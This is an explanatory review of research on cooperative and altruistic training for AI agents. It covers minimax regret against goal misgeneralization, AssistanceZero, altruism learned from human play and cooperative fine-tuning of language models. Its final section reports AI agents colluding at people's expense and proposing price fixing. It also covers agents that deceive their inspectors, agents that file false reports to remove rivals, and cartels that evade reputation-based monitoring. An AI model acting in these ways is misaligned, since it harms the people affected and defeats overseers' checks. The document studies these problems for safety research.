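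Absolute scoring removes the pressure towards w = −1, but an agent trained on its own score still has a reason to be indifferent to others. Macé and colleagues therefore propose also giving agents some reward for benefiting others. This would help people only if the agent learned to count them among the others. An agent that puts a positive weight on other foragers' scores might care about everyone or only about foragers.

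They also suggest replacing zero-sum games with tasks that develop the same abilities, and removing games like chicken, where a reputation for spite is an advantage. They make an exception for methods such as debate, which need the players to oppose each other. Designers could also filter vengeful examples out of human data, or search for situations that provoke conflict and penalise spiteful behaviour there.

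That last measure needs a way to recognise spite. An agent should sometimes punish a defector, and a single act of punishment looks the same whether the agent wants to deter future defection or enjoys the harm. Removing spite could also make a well-meaning AI easier to bully, because rivals would offer it worse deals. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, partly because rivals often won't know how spiteful an AI is. They think reducing spite is only moderately more likely to help than to harm.

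### Searching for situations where goals come apart

All these changes depend on designers guessing which bad goals training might produce. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* studies a method that looks for revealing situations automatically. If V(π; θ) is the average reward of policy π in level θ, the policy's regret in that level is how far it falls short of the best possible policy there:

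G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where the maximum is over all policies π′. Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose worst regret is as small as possible. In effect, the agent trains against an adversary that picks the levels. Suppose a mouse has learned to run to the corner of a maze because the cheese is usually there. It has no regret when the cheese is in the corner, so the adversary moves the cheese somewhere else until the mouse learns to look for it. An impossible level is no use to the adversary, because the best policy fails there too.

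Ordinary training looks for the highest average reward instead, and the paper proves when this leaves room for a wrong goal. Put rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. Call a level distinguishing if a policy can pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and fall more than C short of the best possible reward. In the other levels, anyone who pursues the wrong goal perfectly also does as well as possible on the right one. If distinguishing levels make up a fraction α of training, a policy that ignores the right goal loses at most α on average. Training that stops within ε of the best average can therefore accept this policy whenever

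α ≤ ε.

If 1% of training levels are distinguishing and training stops within 2% of the best average, the wrong goal can survive. If 90% of levels are distinguishing after training and C is 0.5, a policy with that goal falls short by more than 0.45. The theorem doesn't show that training will produce such a policy, only that the average reward gives no reason to reject it.

By contrast, a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum stays within ε of the best reward for any mixture of levels in the training world. Designers need a reward that is correct even in rare situations and a program that can generate those situations, but they don't have to know what the wrong goal is.

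The paper tested this in three grid worlds. In one, the cheese was usually in the corner, and in another it was usually on a dish. The third was the game in which the mouse collected keys to open chests. With ordinary training on random levels, agents learned the wrong goal in the corner and key games until about 10% of levels were distinguishing. In the dish game, about 1% was enough. In the corner game, agents trained with any of the regret-based methods learned the right goal at 1%.

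The results depended heavily on how well the program estimated regret. The strongest adversary, which edited existing levels and was given the best possible score, succeeded in every game at every positive fraction tested, down to one level in 100,000. When it wasn't given that score, it used the best score the agent had ever achieved. In the key game it then did worse than ordinary training, because the agent rarely happened to get a high score in the levels that mattered, so its estimated regret there was small.

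These agents were alone in their mazes. With other players, the adversary would choose co-players as well as levels. It would also need mixed-motive games, because no two-player zero-sum game can be used to distinguish one weight below w = 1 from another. The reward would have to include the human's payoff. If it were only the agent's own score, a better search would make the agent more reliably indifferent to that payoff.

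Hidden information also weakens the guarantee. Suppose a partner always pulls one of two identical levers, and the agent gets a point only if it pulls the same one, without knowing which it will be. The best it can do is choose at random, which leaves a regret of 1/2. The paper's guarantee for hidden information has to allow for this unavoidable regret, so a policy with a harmful goal might still satisfy it. People also change their behaviour in response to an agent, which makes the best possible score with a person hard to define.

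A first experiment could use the grid world suggested earlier, where every object shows its value to both players, and reward the agent for the combined score. Researchers could include only rarely the games that reveal how much weight the agent gives its partner's points, and see whether an adversary finds them. They would then have to test the agent with human partners who weren't part of training.

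### Making the human's goal the agent's task

An assistance game makes the human's goal part of the rules. A human and an assistant act in the same world and receive the same reward,

R(s, h, a; g),

where s is the state of the world, h and a are their actions and g is what the human wants. The human knows g but the assistant doesn't, so it has to infer g from what the human does. The assistant is in much the same position as Ngo's worker, except that its planner is a person.

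Researchers had solved only very small versions of this game, usually with ten or fewer possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used a version of the building game Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals. The human has a blueprint for a house and the assistant doesn't. Both gain 1 point for each correct change to a block and lose 1 for each wrong change.

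Standard reinforcement learning barely worked. The assistant couldn't tell whether a score came from its own actions or the human's, and its early guesses at the blueprint were usually wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered Go and chess by self-play. It adds predictions of the blueprint and of the human's next move, which it uses to search through possible plans. The table gives results with a simulated human and houses that weren't in training:

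| Assistant | House completed | Building actions by the human | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Standard learning, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Real people also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. When AssistanceZero built walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it inferred the right height and removed the others.

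To get even 7.2% from standard learning, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded the assistant only for its own actions. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the human from placing blocks so that it could place them itself. Dividing credit for a shared house can therefore put the assistant's goal in conflict with the human's.

The method also depends on a good model of people. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models, using recordings of 18 games by five people. Models trained only for reward built much faster than people do and predicted people's actions badly. Models that imitated the recordings predicted well but built too slowly. The best compromise combined imitation with planning, as in the Diplomacy agents that stayed close to human play. An assistant with a poor model could misread a person's actions and build the wrong house, even if its reward matched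 the person's. Correcting the assistant would help show whether it had only misunderstood, since it should then change course.

The assistant had no interests of its own in this game and never needed blocks for itself, so the results don't show whether it would give up anything to help a person.

### Learning altruism from people's play

In assistance games, designers specify whose goal an agent should serve. They might instead want the agent to learn from people how much to give up for someone else. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Culturally-attuned AI*, using another version of Overcooked. Two cooks worked in separate kitchens with separate scores, and one had much further to walk for onions. The cook with the shorter walk could pass onions across a small bridge, but this left that cook less time to make soup.

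The experiment had 300 participants in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino. Participants didn't know that the other cook, which asked them for help, was a program. In the first round, Latino participants gave away an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White participants 0.14. The variation within each group was larger than the difference between the groups.

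Oliveira and colleagues then used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. They trained one agent on each group's games. The reward learned from Latino participants placed a higher value on the other cook having an onion and favoured sharing more strongly, both in the original kitchen and in six new layouts.

In a final test, the agents had to decide at each step whether to keep their money or donate one unit to a poorer agent. The agent trained on the Latino group's games donated more often. The researchers built by hand much of the connection that let the learned value carry over from soup to money. They told the program to treat "the other agent has an onion" as a case of "the other agent has the resource", kept the value it had learned, and trained the agent on the new task with that reward. An agent that places a higher value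 on the other having money will donate more. It is still unknown whether an agent can recognise for itself that money matters to someone in the way onions did.

The researchers also did not check whether the two groups of people would differ in the donation task. Participants who helped in the game lost points but no money. Rajesh Rao, the senior author, says in the University of Washington's account of the study that he expects the method to scale with more, and more varied, data. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that the method could also learn prejudice from people who show it.

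Still, the approach addresses a gap in self-play. The value placed on the other player's success comes from people who believed they were helping another player, so designers don't have to choose w themselves. But the learned reward refers only to "the other agent", and in both tests that agent was a program.

### Does cooperative training carry over?

Language models may need less help connecting one situation with another. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on a team version of the prisoner's dilemma and then placed it in a very different environment.

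In the training game, two teams of five agents play ten rounds. In each round, the members of each team argue in turn and then vote on whether to cooperate. A larger model, Kimi-K2, produced example arguments, and for fine-tuning the researchers kept those that defended cooperation on principle, whatever the other team did. A team of five unmodified Qwen agents cooperated in 24.8% of rounds. Replacing one of them with the fine-tuned model raised this to 62.2%, and a team made up entirely of fine-tuned models cooperated in 95.6% of rounds. A model fine-tuned on general reasoning had no such effect, and a team made up entirely of these models cooperated in only 31% of rounds.

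The new world, Sugarscape, is a grid where 100 agents need both sugar and spice to survive. Most run short of one and have to trade with neighbours, who can break a deal after agreeing to it. Hsing and colleagues ran one population of fine-tuned models and another of unmodified ones, and told both to be self-interested exploiters. The fine-tuned agents completed a trade in 91.5% of their encounters, compared with 21.6% for the unmodified agents. Among agents that died of old age or starvation, 85% of the fine-tuned ones reached old age, compared with 13% of the unmodified ones.

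This is a large effect in a game the model was not trained on. But trading also kept the agents alive, so a competent selfish agent had good reason to trade. The unmodified agents may have been worse at negotiating rather than less considerate. Testing whether agents make offers that would save a starving neighbour but bring the giver nothing would separate the two explanations.

Every agent in the successful population was also a copy of the same fine-tuned model. Hsing and colleagues ran a further experiment with mixed populations, which is more informative about strangers. Here the trained agents began with altruistic instructions and the untrained ones with neutral instructions:

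| Share of trained agents | Completed trades, trained with untrained | Completed trades, untrained with untrained |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 34.8% |
| 20% | 82.9% | 34.5% |
| 40% | 78.4% | 30.2% |
| 50% | 76.1% | 38.2% |

The trained agents did well with partners unlike themselves, although their altruistic instructions may explain part of this. Cooperation hardly spread to trades between two untrained agents. It rose late in the simulation when half the population was trained, but when 20% was trained, it was lower at that stage than with no trained agents.

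In the team game, cooperation spread through argument. When a trained agent could announce its vote but not its reasons, its team cooperated 38% of the time instead of 62%. Argument can also spread defection. A model fine-tuned to argue for defecting cut cooperation in a team of Llama models from 62% to 13%.

None of these agents played with a person. The closest evidence is that the trained agents succeeded with untrained partners, but those partners were also language models that negotiated in much the same way.

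### Cooperation against people

Even if these methods work, they may produce agents that cooperate with one another at people's expense. Hubinger compares this to how humans might treat aliens very different from themselves. The vending agents that proposed fixing prices are a mild example.

This makes supervision harder, because developers often want one AI to check another, and a checker that cooperates too readily with the system it is checking is useless. In debate training, the critic gains exactly what the solver loses, so the two can't both earn more by agreeing to fool the judge. That is a reason to keep some contests zero-sum, as Macé and colleagues allow. Rewarding the critic for the solver's success as well would weaken the protection.

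Hubinger suggests inspecting agents before release by using tools that show what a network is computing and by trying to provoke bad behaviour. He thinks this could plausibly catch an agent that had learned a simple substitute goal. He doubts it would catch one that was trying to deceive its inspectors, unless the checks were part of training and stopped deception from developing.

Agents could also police one another while people set the rules. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested this in simulated social media marketing, competition between chatbots, and a shared fishery. The agents knew the rules and could report anyone who broke them. At first, a single report was enough to remove an agent.

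Half the agents in each simulation were "bad". Some had been fine-tuned on unrelated material, such as insecure code and bad advice, and others were prompted to win at all costs. The good agents mostly reported honestly. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, the fine-tuned bad agents often filed false reports, and the system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. Nobody had trained these agents to abuse reports, but some reasoned explicitly about using reports to eliminate competitors.

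In the fishery, the same agents' reports were mostly accurate. Each agent benefited when a competitor who overfished was removed, so honest reporting served its interests. The abuse seems to have depended on both the agents' character and the incentives. Competition alone doesn't explain it, because the good agents faced the same competition, and adding more competitors made no clear difference.

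Ye and Steinhardt then had a small language model check reports, and gave each agent a reputation that determined how much its reports counted. In their most reliable version, an agent with v confirmed reports and f false ones has the reputation

(2 + v) / (3 + v + k · (1 + 2 + … + f)),

where k sets the penalty for false reports. A new agent starts at 2/3. With k = 3, one confirmed and one false report bring it down to 3/7, and two of each bring it down to 2/7. Each further false report costs more than the last, so an agent can't keep a good reputation by mixing honest reports with lies. This version ranked first or second among five in 11 of 12 combinations of simulation and type of bad agent.

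It still does not protect against agents that agree to stay silent. Reputation changes only when an agent files a report, so cartel members who never report one another all keep their starting score of 2/3. People would need another source of information, such as random inspections or a reward for reporting real violations, and the reward would have to be worth more to an agent than its place in the cartel.
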